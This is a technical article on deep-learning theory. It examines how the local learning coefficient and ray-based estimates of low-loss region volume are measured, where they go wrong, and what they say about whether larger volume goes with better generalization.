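The local coefficient can vary along a set of zero-loss solutions. For the loss x²y⁴, the coefficient is ¼ near (1, 0), where the loss behaves like y⁴, and ½ near (0, 1), where it behaves like x².

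Unlike the Hessian's trace, the coefficient does not depend on how we scale the weights. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which can change k but not λ. The toy network therefore has the same coefficient, ½, at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1).

However, a function with a low coefficient is not necessarily simple. Lau and colleagues gave an example in reply to a critique by Skalse. Their model has one weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the squared error grows as w¹⁶, so the lookup table has a coefficient of 1/16, compared with 1/2 for the much simpler f₁. They consider the example contrived, but it shows that λ measures how easily a particular architecture can represent a function.

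### Estimating the coefficient by noisy descent

To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues sample parameter settings near w\* from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²)

where L is now the training loss. The number β sets how strongly the distribution favors low loss, and theory recommends β = 1/log n. The γ term is a quadratic restraint that works like a spring attached to w\*. The method for drawing samples is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added noise:

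1. Start at w = w\*.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a small batch of examples.
3. Add (ε/2)[γ(w\* − w) − nβg] to w, plus random noise with variance ε in every coordinate.
4. Repeat until the loss stops rising, discard the steps up to that point, and keep going.
5. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at w\*, and multiply by nβ.

The last step follows from the volume law. If V(c) is proportional to c^λ, the volume at loss levels near c is proportional to c^(λ − 1). Weighting this volume by e^(−nβc) gives a distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ. This argument uses only the volume at each loss level, so the region can have any shape.

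### What the estimator assumes instead

The restraint has to be strong enough to keep the samples near w\* but not so strong that it overwhelms the loss gradient. Lau and colleagues warn that a weak restraint can let the sampler move to an area with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula that shows how the restraint affects a quadratic loss. With perfect sampling, a direction with curvature μ contributes

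½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. Directions with curvature far above γ/(nβ) contribute nearly ½, while those far below it contribute almost nothing, even though any positive curvature should count as ½.

Ji and colleagues could not find a suitable restraint strength for Pythia-1B. Under the standard restraint, the samples moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the restraint was strong enough to preserve the predictions, it alone determined the samples. They instead changed one component at a time, either an attention head or a feed-forward block, and kept only the samples that preserved the predictions. They also calculated what curvature alone would give on the same samples, to check whether the estimate adds anything to the Hessian.

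The estimate also depends on the choice of β, which in theory cancels out only in the limit of large nβ. Even with perfect sampling of the loss x²y² over the whole square, the estimate would be 0.31 at nβ = 30 and 0.42 at nβ = 72,000, compared with a true value of 0.5.

The sampler may also fail to explore the region. Near the tip of an arm of the cross, at c = 0.0001, the region extends only 0.01 to either side. A random walk with steps of that size needs about 10,000 steps to travel a distance of 1. If a narrow passage leads to another part of the region, the sampler may never find it. The recorded loss can level off anyway, so nothing in the run would show that the sampler had not explored the whole region.

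No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly in such landscapes. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the standard proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. The loss of a deep linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M, so its gradient exceeds that limit when M > 1.

Even a perfect estimate of λ leaves out the constant k. Doubling every width of an ellipsoid multiplies its volume by 2^N without changing the exponent. Suppose one network's region has volume c^100 and another's has volume 10^500 c^200. At a threshold of 0.01, the second region is 10^300 times larger, even though its exponent is larger. The first is larger only at thresholds below 0.00001. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate local volume, which is the region's size at a chosen threshold.

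### Tests against known answers

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on randomly generated deep linear networks with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely over the whole range, both at exact solutions and at solutions found by SGD. For the larger networks, they ran 50,000 sampling steps per estimate and discarded the first 90%.

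The theoretical formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the solutions, but Lau and colleagues sampled around randomly chosen solutions, which can have higher coefficients. The "true" values in the comparison were therefore only lower bounds on the coefficients at those solutions.

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this problem by constructing solutions whose own coefficients they could calculate. They compared five sampling methods and found systematic errors. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. Two variants that adapt the step size for each weight overestimated it at typical solutions. They could test typical solutions only in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation is too slow for larger ones.

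The tests at the most degenerate solutions used networks with up to 100 million parameters. The adaptive variants of SGLD did best on the larger networks, and they were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. In networks with 10 million parameters, plain SGLD was accurate only at step sizes where many of its runs broke down.

These tests are easier than real applications in two ways. When comparing typical and degenerate solutions, Hitchcock and Hoogland chose the step size that gave the most accurate results for each sampler, which requires knowing the correct answer. Deep linear networks also lack the more extreme kinds of degeneracy. Their coefficient is always half the local codimension of the solution set (the number of parameters minus the set's dimension), whereas in other models it can be lower. For x²y⁴, the codimension is 1, but the coefficient is ¼ instead of ½.

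For ordinary networks, researchers can only check whether the estimates are consistent. In a small ReLU network, Lau and colleagues got similar results from SGLD and from a slower sampler that uses all the data and corrects its numerical errors. They also rescaled neighboring layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same. For that test, they had to set each layer's step size by hand, using the known rescaling factor.

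### Measurements of large language models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues also cited work on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. It is the largest model they list as measured with this coefficient or related methods.

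The Pythia estimates were only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. They used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, so a direction needs a curvature of 10 to contribute even ¼ to the estimate. For models with at least a billion parameters, they ran four chains of only 100 steps each. Chains that are too short also make estimates too low.

By a rough calculation, the restraint could make the estimate ten million times too small. Suppose all 6.9 billion directions had a curvature of 10^−6, the value that dominated Granziol's estimate for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The true coefficient would be 3.45 billion, but the formula for a quadratic loss gives an estimate of 345. So an estimate in the hundreds is not good evidence that a model is highly degenerate.

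As an independent check, Urdshals and colleagues compressed the models by rounding their weights to a limited number of values. They recorded how many values each model needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over much of training, this number grew almost linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of at least 0.98. The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities rise during training and would correlate even if they had little else in common. The fits also leave out some checkpoints.

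Their theory predicts that each weight needs about (λ/N) log₂(1/c) bits for a loss tolerance of c. With λ = 500, N = 6.9 billion and c = 0.5, that is less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. The formula leaves out the constant k, which can add whole bits per weight in a space with billions of dimensions. At such a high threshold, k may matter far more than the exponent.

Urdshals and colleagues use the estimates only to compare checkpoints of one model under the same settings. This assumes that the bias stays about the same throughout training, which they describe as a hypothesis.

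## Estimating volume along random rays

The learning coefficient describes how fast a low-loss region shrinks, but not how large it is at a given threshold. Huang and colleagues estimate the size from the lengths of random rays, which are straight lines from a trained network to the edge of the region. Scherlis and Belrose refined the method. The estimates are almost always too small, sometimes by millions of orders of magnitude, and the shortfall can vary between networks.

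### From ray lengths to a volume

For a network with n parameters, the basic method has four steps:

1. Draw a normally distributed random number for each parameter. Together, these numbers give a direction u, with every direction equally likely.
2. Move from the anchor along u and find the distance r(u) at which the cost first reaches the threshold. The cost can be the training loss or another function.
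3. Repeat this for k directions.
4. Average the n-th powers of the distances and multiply by ω_n, the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

V ≈ ω_n · (1/k) Σ r(uᵢ)ⁿ

The ray length is raised to the n-th power because a narrow cone of rays of length r is a slice of a ball of radius r, whose volume is ω_n rⁿ. In the plane, for example, the area of a pie slice grows with the square of its radius.

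With infinitely many rays, the formula gives the exact volume of the star-shaped region visible from the anchor. The research group EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose developed their version, chose star-shaped sets because they cover a fairly wide range of shapes and their volume is practical to estimate.

With a realistic number of rays, the longest one determines the estimate, because raising each length to the n-th power turns small differences into enormous ones. Scherlis and Belrose found that the average nearly equaled its largest term even in a network with 4,810 parameters.

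### Volumes of poisoned networks

Huang and colleagues used the method to ask why training rarely finds networks that fit the training data but fail on new data. To produce such networks on purpose, they trained on a poisoned loss:

(1 − β) × average of −log p over the training set + β × average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The poison set contains further examples of the same kind, and the second term rewards the network for getting them wrong. Raising β, the poison factor, makes the network generalize worse.

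One dataset was SVHN, photographs of house numbers, whose 531,000 extra images could serve as poison. A normally trained ResNet-18 labeled 97.1% of the test images correctly, and a poisoned one 28.2%. Both started from the same weights and labeled every training image correctly.

They then traced 3,000 rays from each network and stopped each ray where the ordinary training loss reached 0.1. Networks with lower test accuracy had smaller measured volumes. The regions around good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones, so they concluded that a random search would almost never find a bad one.

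A small difference in ray length can produce such a gap. If the SVHN classifier had 269,722 parameters, like the CIFAR-10 version, rays 9% longer would make the volume 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. The conclusion therefore depends on how closely ray length corresponds to volume.

### Unequal widths and the sampling error

Consider an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with a half-width of 1 in half of the directions and 10 in the other half. Its volume depends on the geometric mean of the half-widths, which is √10, or about 3.16. In units of ω_n, the volume is 10^500,000.

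By the formula given earlier, a typical ray from the center has a length of about

√(1 / (½ · 1 + ½ · 0.01)) ≈ 1.41

This is the square root of the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths. Its millionth power is about 10^148,000. The estimate is too small by about 350,000 orders of magnitude, or 0.35 per dimension.

Straight rays from the center can reach all of the missing volume, because an ellipsoid is convex. But nearly all of that volume lies about 7.1 from the center, in directions with 99% of their squared length in the wide half of the dimensions. Only about one random ray in 10^350,000 points in such a direction.

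Using more rays hardly improves the estimate. In this example, the volumes calculated from single rays have a standard deviation of about 300 orders of magnitude. The largest volume from 1,000 rays is typically about 1,000 orders of magnitude above the average, which is still about 350,000 orders of magnitude too low. Repeated estimates would agree closely with one another but would all be far too low.

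*Hessian and Basin volume*, an introductory post on flatness, similarly argues that with far too few rays, the method mostly measures the trace of the Hessian, which depends mainly on the steepest directions, whereas the volume depends on the determinant.

### Bends and the shape error

Even infinitely many rays would miss whatever lies behind a bend. Take a flat ring with an inner radius of 0.99 and an outer radius of 1.01, and place the anchor at radius 1. A line of sight that just touches the inner edge can continue until it meets the outer edge. It ends at an angle around the ring of

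arccos(0.99/1) + arccos(0.99/1.01) ≈ 0.341 radians

from the anchor. Counting both sides, the visible part spans 10.9% of the full circle, so at most 11% of the ring's area is visible. The exact figure is 8.8%, because near the far ends only a sliver along the outer edge can be seen. Moving the anchor to the outer edge, the best viewpoint, raises it to only 10.6%.

A simple network has almost exactly this low-loss region. If each of the two hidden neurons in the toy network must use the same weight for its input and output, the loss is (u₁² + u₂² − 1)². At a threshold of 0.0004, the low-loss region is a ring with inner and outer radii very close to 0.99 and 1.01.

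Suppose a region is the product of 1,000 such rings, with 2,000 parameters in all. A straight segment stays inside the region only if its projection onto each ring's plane stays inside that ring. The visible share is therefore at most 0.1085^1000, or about 1 part in 10^964.

This error has a different cause from the one due to unequal widths. Rays can reach every part of the ellipsoid, but random rays almost never point toward most of its volume. In the product of rings, most of the volume lies where no ray can reach it without first leaving the region.

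We know how much of the rings' volume the rays miss only because we chose the rings' shape. For an ordinary deep network, we can't estimate the missed share from the rays alone, because each ray stops where the visible part ends.

### Infinite regions and the choice of measure

Ordinary volume can also be the wrong quantity to estimate, since some regions have infinite volume. *Hessian and Basin volume* points out that ray estimates for such a region keep growing as the number of rays increases, because they have no finite value to approach.

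The toy network's strip along the curve uv = 1 is one such region. Fan and colleagues derived a formula for the area visible from a point on the curve. At a threshold of 0.01, this area is 0.24 from every point. Fan and colleagues consider this stability under rescaling an advantage of the method, but the visible area is a vanishing share of the strip.

We can make the total volume finite by giving some parts of parameter space more weight, but the choice of weights affects which network's region counts as larger.

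### Sending rays toward flat directions

Scherlis and Belrose address the sampling error with a preconditioner, a matrix P that stretches flat directions more than steep ones. They draw a random direction u as before but follow the ray along v = Pu, so more rays point toward the far parts of the region. They correct for this uneven sampling by using (r/|v|)ⁿ instead of rⁿ as each ray's contribution. P must have determinant 1 so that it leaves volumes unchanged.

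For the ellipsoid above, the ideal P stretches the wide directions by √10 and shrinks the narrow ones by the same factor. Every ray then contributes exactly 10^500,000, so one ray is enough. A weaker P that stretches and shrinks by only 10^(1/4) still leaves an error of 0.12 orders of magnitude per dimension, or about 120,000 orders of magnitude in total.

For a quadratic cost, the ideal preconditioner is proportional to H^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian. Large networks have too many parameters for this, so Scherlis and Belrose approximate the Hessian's diagonal using the second moment, a running average of each weight's squared gradient that the Adam optimizer already stores. They add a constant to keep the preconditioner's stretching finite, and choose the constant that gives the largest volume estimate.

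A preconditioner changes where the rays point, but each ray still stops at its first crossing. In the product of 1,000 rings, even a perfect preconditioner could recover at most 1 part in 10^964 of the volume.

### Weighting by the starting distribution

Scherlis and Belrose weight volume by the distribution of random starting weights, usually a Gaussian centered at zero, by replacing rⁿ with an integral of the Gaussian density along the ray. A ray that never leaves the region then contributes a finite amount. With a million parameters and a standard deviation of 1, nearly all of that amount comes from distances within a few units of 1,000.

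Measuring a region by its probability instead of its volume solves the problem of infinite size, but it can create a new sampling error. Suppose the loss is zero everywhere, so that the region is the whole space and its probability is exactly 1. Suppose also that the anchor is a typical draw of a million starting weights. From the anchor, most of the probability lies in directions about 45 degrees from the direction of the origin. Random rays run almost at right angles to the direction of the origin, so they give an estimate of about 10^−217,000 instead of 1. A preconditioner based on curvature cannot correct this error, because the curvature is zero in every direction.

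Weighting can also make the shape error depend on the anchor's position. Suppose both starting weights in the toy network have a standard deviation of 1. The part of the low-loss strip visible from (1, 1) then holds about 83% of the probability on that branch of the curve, while the part visible from the equivalent point (10, 0.1) holds less than a millionth.

### Comparing outputs instead of losses

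The third change is to measure a behavioral neighborhood, using the average KL divergence from the anchor's outputs instead of the training loss. This helps because the KL divergence is zero at the anchor and never negative, so the anchor is always a minimum. The training loss often still falls in some directions from a trained network.

Scherlis and Belrose expect such a neighborhood to be more compact and to fit a star shape better. It leaves out most other solutions because their outputs differ from the anchor's.

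But it still includes settings that give the same outputs, such as reordered copies of the anchor or the rest of the toy network's curved strip. Comparing outputs can therefore reduce the hidden share but does not remove the shape error.

The neighborhood also depends on the examples used for the comparison. Scherlis and Belrose used 20 text sequences totaling 10,926 tokens for Pythia 31M, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Most of the vocabulary therefore cannot appear in the sample, and the input weights for the missing tokens can change freely without affecting the result.

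### Digits, photographs and text

Scherlis and Belrose tested the method on three networks, with a KL threshold of 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). The smallest, the 4,810-parameter network, was trained on images of handwritten digits. With 3,000 rays, preconditioners based on the Hessian's diagonal or Adam's second moments gave estimates that were similar to each other and much larger than those from plain rays.

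The full Hessian hardly improved on plain rays, although it would be the ideal choice for an ellipsoid, and Scherlis and Belrose find this surprising. They suspect that the directions of lowest curvature at the anchor are slightly misaligned with the region's longest directions, but they can't explain why using only the diagonal helps so much.

The toy network shows how a preconditioner based on curvature can stretch a flat direction too much. At (1, 1), the curvature is 4 across the strip and 0 along it. With an added constant of 0.1, the preconditioner's formula stretches the flat direction 21 times as much as the steep one. But the strip bends, so at a loss threshold of 0.01, a straight line from (1, 1) stays inside it only about six times as far in the flat direction as in the steep one.

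The second network was a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, a poisoned version had a smaller estimated volume than a normal one, with and without preconditioning. Without preconditioning, the estimate for the normal network depended on a single outlier among 1,000 rays, and that outlier almost reached the range of the preconditioned rays.

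Earlier in training, until about step 30,000, the poisoned network had the larger estimated volume. Around that step, its performance on new images began to diverge sharply from its performance on the poison set. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poison at first held back the network's learning, which slowed the decline in its volume, and that the network later overfitted. The networks' volumes at a given step therefore partly reflect how much each has learned.

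The third network was Pythia 31M. Its estimated volume dropped quickly at the start of training and then declined smoothly. Preconditioning raised the estimates throughout, but the trend stayed much the same.

The final estimate, a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000, corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per parameter, which is more than it would take to store every weight as an ordinary 32-bit number. The volume estimate may be far too low, or the starting distribution may be a poor guide to trained weights, which can grow well beyond their initial range. In either case, the figure is not a good measure of how much information we need to describe the model.

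### How rays make a region look quadratic

Scherlis and Belrose also varied the KL threshold for Pythia. The estimated volume grew roughly in proportion to the threshold raised to the power n/2, as it would for an ellipsoid. This conflicts with measurements of the learning coefficient, which give much smaller exponents. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their estimator is at fault, because an estimate from a small number of rays is nearly insensitive to very flat directions.

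A simple cost function supports this suspicion. Let the cost rise as x² in half of the directions and as x⁴ in the other half. By the volume law described earlier, the exponent is

½ · (n/2) + ¼ · (n/2) = 3n/8

At a low threshold ε, a random ray ends where the x² terms reach the threshold, at a distance of about √(2ε). The n-th power of this distance grows as ε^(n/2), so the rays give a volume exponent of n/2 instead of 3n/8. Measuring an exponent of n/2 along random rays is therefore weak evidence that the region is an ellipsoid.

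The ConvNeXt results followed the same law for thresholds between 10^−5 and 10^−2. At 10^−6, the poisoned network's volume collapsed, perhaps because of rounding errors. At high thresholds, the Adam preconditioner failed for both models.

### Why lower bounds cannot rank two networks

The method usually underestimates the volume but almost never overestimates it by much. If the rays are exact, the estimate averages to the correct volume V over all possible draws of rays. Estimates can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality the chance that one exceeds cV is at most 1/c. Otherwise, those large estimates alone would raise the average above V. The chance of overestimating by 100 orders of magnitude is therefore at most 1 in 10^100.

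No similar limit applies to how far the estimate can fall below the true volume. The estimate is therefore almost certainly a lower bound on the volume of the visible region, up to an error that is negligible on this scale, and so also on the volume of the whole region, which contains the visible part.

This lets Scherlis and Belrose compare preconditioners on the same network, because the largest estimate must be the closest to the truth. The plain method's error is at least the gap between the plain and preconditioned estimates, which they put at millions of orders of magnitude. The error could be much larger, because the preconditioned estimate may itself be far too low.

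The guarantee depends on finding where each ray first leaves the region. Scherlis and Belrose use binary search, which repeatedly halves an interval with one end inside the region and the other outside. If a ray leaves the region and re-enters it, as rays often do in the oscillator basins described earlier, the search can settle on a later exit. It then counts the gap as part of the region, so the estimate can exceed the true volume. Fan and colleagues instead check about 100 points along each ray, which can still miss a narrow gap.

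Two lower bounds do not reveal which of two volumes is larger. Suppose network A's region is a ball of radius 2 in a million dimensions, and network B's is the ellipsoid with half-widths of 1 and 10. With 1,000 plain rays from the center of each, we would typically get these values, in units of ω_n:

| Region | True volume | Ray estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A: all half-widths 2 | 10^301,000 | 10^301,000 |
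| B: half the half-widths 1, half 10 | 10^500,000 | 10^149,000 |

B's region is larger than A's by about 199,000 orders of magnitude, but the estimate from random rays is larger for A by about 152,000 orders of magnitude. Both estimates are valid lower bounds, and both would hardly change if we repeated the measurement. To conclude from them that A's region is larger, we would need an upper bound on B's volume or a reason to think that the two estimates are too low by similar amounts.

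The errors cancel if the two regions have the same shape and differ only in size. Doubling every width doubles the length of every ray, so the estimated ratio of volumes is correct. But networks trained in different ways may not have regions of the same shape. Preconditioning can also make the errors differ, because the normal and poisoned networks have gradient records from different training losses, and one set of records may correct the rays better than the other.

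A modest difference in shape would be enough to distort the gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude between normal and poisoned SVHN networks. With 269,722 parameters, the tenfold difference in widths in our ellipsoid causes an error of about 95,000 orders of magnitude. If one network's region had that shape and the other's were round, the error could reverse which region measures as larger.

### The case for relative comparisons

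Fan and colleagues acknowledge these shortcomings but argue that they do not matter if the differences between networks are larger than the errors. They consider this true of the networks they studied. The trends were similar with 50 rays and with 500, and at different loss thresholds. The overall pattern also held without the filter normalization described earlier.

These checks make it unlikely that the trends come from an unlucky draw of rays. For some pairs of networks, the ray lengths hardly overlapped, so one network clearly has longer typical rays, which is useful information about flatness. But an error that comes from a region's shape would persist even with a million rays, so agreement between these runs does not measure it.

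They also argue that local volume may be more meaningful than total volume, which can be infinite and can include networks with very different test losses. Leaving out the hidden part is not an error if the visible region is the intended target, which is a reasonable choice for comparing how networks respond to random disturbances. However, the volume hypothesis concerns the total amount of parameter space that leads to each kind of behavior, and that total includes the hidden part.

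Scherlis and Belrose write that it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume. The estimates fall during training and end lower for poisoned networks, which they take as signs that the estimates at least correlate with the true volume. They suggest choosing ray directions with SGLD, the noisy gradient descent method used to estimate the learning coefficient. This could further reduce the sampling error, but each point counted would still need a straight line back to the anchor that stays inside the basin.

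### Counting points without a line of sight

Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, estimate the average of e^(−100L) over a shell, the set of all points at a fixed distance from the trained network. Here L is the training loss plus a small penalty on large weights. Each point's contribution depends only on L at that point, so the method doesn't require a straight low-loss path from the trained network.

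Random points on the shell would almost all have high loss, so the estimate uses sequential Monte Carlo. It starts with many points spread over the shell and introduces a preference for low loss in stages. Each stage copies the better points, discards many of the worse ones and moves the remaining points at random. Combining the average weights from each stage gives an estimate for the whole shell.

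They tested the method on a perceptron, for which they could calculate the answer separately in the limit of many weights. The estimates approached the calculated curve as the number of weights rose from 40 to 320. This is a better check than ray estimators have had on neural networks, though the calculation relies on the replica method, which is not rigorous.

Bae and Jeong's results on small image classifiers include direct evidence against a star shape. In a star-shaped region, the share of the shell that lies inside cannot rise with distance, because a ray that has left the region never returns. Similarly, if the loss never fell along any ray from the anchor, the average of e^(−100L) could not rise with distance. When they randomized many of the training labels, the average fell sharply and then rose over a range of distances. If the estimates are accurate, the loss must fall again along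 some rays, and a method that stops at the first crossing would miss this.

The average also includes points with fairly high loss, so the rise does not mean that good solutions reappear farther out. In the most complex synthetic datasets, the points that contributed at the largest distance labeled only about 60% of the training examples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The method therefore doesn't measure what share of a region with a strict loss threshold is hidden from the anchor.

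It is also much harder to apply to large models. Bae and Jeong's neural networks had about 2,500 parameters, while the largest model that Scherlis and Belrose measured had 31 million. Sampling from the whole parameter space would avoid choosing an anchor, but Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) write in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that recent experiments on the hypothesis have produced seemingly contradictory results.

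## Whether larger volume goes with better generalization

Experiments on the volume hypothesis seem to contradict one another partly because researchers use the name for two claims. One is about the size of the single low-loss region around a trained network, and the other is about the total volume of all networks that fit the training data and generalize well. Pakman and colleagues define the hypothesis by total volume, and note that Fan and colleagues, like Scherlis and Belrose, define it by single regions.

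### Single regions and total volume

In the single-region version, training tends to end in large regions, and networks in large regions tend to generalize well. EleutherAI puts the odds that training ends in region A instead of region B at roughly the ratio of their volumes.

In the total-volume version, networks that generalize fill most of the volume occupied by networks that fit the training data. They can be in one region or many.

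Evidence for one version doesn't necessarily support the other. Suppose random starting weights have a probability of 10^−1000 of falling in one large region where networks only memorize, and a probability of 10^−1010 of falling in each of 10^30 small regions where networks generalize. The large region is ten billion times the size of any small one, so comparing single regions favors memorizing. But the small regions have a combined probability of 10^−980, so a random search that stops at the first low-loss network would almost certainly find one that generalizes.

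### Networks trained on more data

Earlier ray measurements compared normal networks with poisoned ones, which generalize worse and have smaller measured regions. Fan and colleagues instead studied networks that generalize better because they had more training data. They trained networks on subsets of different sizes, then measured all the regions using the loss on the same small subset, which every network had trained on.

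Their main tasks were MNIST, CIFAR-10, arithmetic modulo 97 and the swiss roll, in which a network separates points arranged in spirals. They followed 500 random rays from each network until the loss reached 0.1, or 0.01 for the arithmetic task.

Networks trained on only 60 MNIST images generalized far worse than networks trained on all 60,000, yet had much larger regions when both were measured using the loss on those 60 images. The table compares training on all the data with training on 0.1% of it. The last column gives the exponent α. When each network is measured on its own training data, the length of the longest ray shrinks with the number of training examples D, roughly as D^α.

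| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, all data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.7% | 67.5% | −0.18 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.1% | 70.5% | −0.09 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 19.7% | −0.34 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 75.5% | 23.0% | −0.23 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 88.2% | 63.9% | −0.37 |

For the fully connected MNIST network, using a thousand times as much data shortens the longest ray by a factor of about 3.5. With roughly 235,000 parameters, that reduces the estimated volume by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. The exponent depends on the method, changing to −0.26 with a loss threshold of 0.01 and to −0.09 without filter normalization.

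Fan and colleagues explain the benefit of more data by its effect on the volume of low-loss regions. With a small dataset, networks that generalize poorly occupy a large low-loss region, and training usually ends there. Adding data raises the loss in that region until it no longer counts as low. The regions of networks that generalize better shrink less, so they become the largest ones left.

A small region does not by itself indicate good generalization, since adding mislabeled examples equal to about 3% of the training set also made the measured regions noticeably smaller. With the training data fixed, small batches and sharpness-aware minimization led to larger regions and better test accuracy. Whether larger volume goes with better or worse generalization therefore depends on how researchers obtain the networks they compare.

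On the four image datasets tested, networks trained on a given subset always had larger regions on that subset than networks trained on more data. On the swiss roll and arithmetic tasks, this failed once the subsets were large enough. Fan and colleagues reply that there may be many such small regions, with a large combined volume. That is possible, but they measured single regions and did not estimate the combined volume. If a large region supports the hypothesis and a small one can be explained by assuming there are many like it, measuring single regions cannot refute the hypothesis.

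### Volume during grokking

Fan and colleagues also measured volume during grokking, in a network with one hidden layer that learned arithmetic modulo 97 from about a third of the possible examples. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose sharply. The estimated volume fell steadily throughout, even while test accuracy was flat. In long runs on MNIST, the volume changed only slightly.

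This seems to conflict with the idea that a network with a smaller local volume is more complex, because Fan and colleagues cite work finding that networks become simpler during grokking, as measured by how far they can be compressed. However, Fan and colleagues measured the volume of a region of low training loss. Scherlis and Belrose usually measure the volume of a behavioral neighborhood, weighted by the distribution of starting weights, and the two volumes need not change together.

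EleutherAI found that the volume of weighted behavioral neighborhoods predicted learning poorly. Its researchers varied the depth of small networks, the scale of their starting weights, and their activation function (the rule by which each neuron responds to its input). They expected deeper networks and larger starting weights to give more complex functions and therefore smaller volumes, but did not find this in untrained networks.

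They then trained networks on modular addition. Volume generally fell during training, as in earlier work. But networks with ReLU activations had similar volumes to those with GELU activations, even though more of the GELU networks grokked. Final volumes also did not correlate well with how the networks learned.

### Ray results without the star-shaped assumption

Both studies measured only the star-shaped region visible from each network, but some of their findings hold whatever the shape of the full region. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, random steps from the networks trained on little data went farther before reaching the loss threshold than any random steps from the networks trained on all the data. This refutes the claim that networks which tolerate larger random changes always generalize better.

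The ranking of regions by volume depends on their shape, because the hidden parts of two regions could reverse their order. The explanation that training on a small dataset misses the better networks because their regions are smaller also depends on shape. The power law is reliable only as a description of the longest of 500 rays.

The grokking result needs the most reinterpretation. With the training data and loss threshold fixed, the low-loss region is a fixed set. If a run stays inside it, the early and late networks lie in the same connected region, so that region's volume cannot have changed. Only the part that random rays detect from the network's current position shrank.

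EleutherAI's negative result does not refute either version of the hypothesis. A better estimate of volume might predict learning where this one failed.

### Guess and check

The simplest method that assumes no shape is to draw all the weights at random, check whether the network labels every training example correctly, and repeat until one does. The networks that pass are a random sample of all the networks that fit the training data, weighted by the distribution used for the draws. Their average test accuracy therefore tests the total-volume version without an anchor or any straight lines.

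This method requires so much computation that it is practical only for tiny datasets. If 16 examples in two classes are labeled at random, the labels are all correct with probability 1 in 65,536. For 32 examples, the probability is about 1 in 4.3 billion.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, found that two methods that use no gradients, pattern search and guess and check, reached test accuracy similar to that of SGD. They concluded that networks can generalize without gradient descent. They used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1.

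Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this similarity to the large starting weights. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already very low once the network classifies every example correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops improving the network while some examples are still close to the boundary between the classes.

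Each method produced 2,000 networks that correctly labeled the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. Guess and check averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images, and SGD from Chiang and colleagues' starting weights averaged 83.6%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve with the standard weights, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks leaves the predicted labels unchanged.

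Networks that generalize as well as those from properly started SGD must therefore be rare among the networks that fit. This counts against a strong form of the hypothesis, in which SGD does no better than a random draw. The results are still consistent with a weaker form, in which most of the volume generalizes to some extent but less well than trained networks do, since 82.8% is far better than the 50% expected from guessing.

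The comparison between guess and check and SGD depends on what counts as fitting the data. Guess and check accepts any network that gets all the labels right, however narrowly, while SGD goes on to separate the classes by a wider margin. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guess and check, test accuracy improved in almost every case. The margin may not explain the whole difference, because after a single pass through the data, SGD networks had margins similar to those of guess-and-check networks but still generalized better on average.

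### The Wang–Landau algorithm

Guess and check is infeasible for larger datasets because a random labeling of 600 images in ten classes is correct with probability 10^−600. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001 to count the states of a physical system at each energy, can estimate volumes this small.

Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so that volume is simply a number of networks. Let g(A, Q) be the number of networks with A correct training labels and a test accuracy of Q. An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time among the most common networks, which fit badly. Their algorithm makes each accuracy pair less attractive the more often the walk visits it:

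1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), set all visit counts to zero, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by f, and add one to its visit count.
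5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visits are nearly even, for example when every pair has at least 80% of the average count. Then reset the counts and replace f with its square root.
6. Stop when f is very close to 1.

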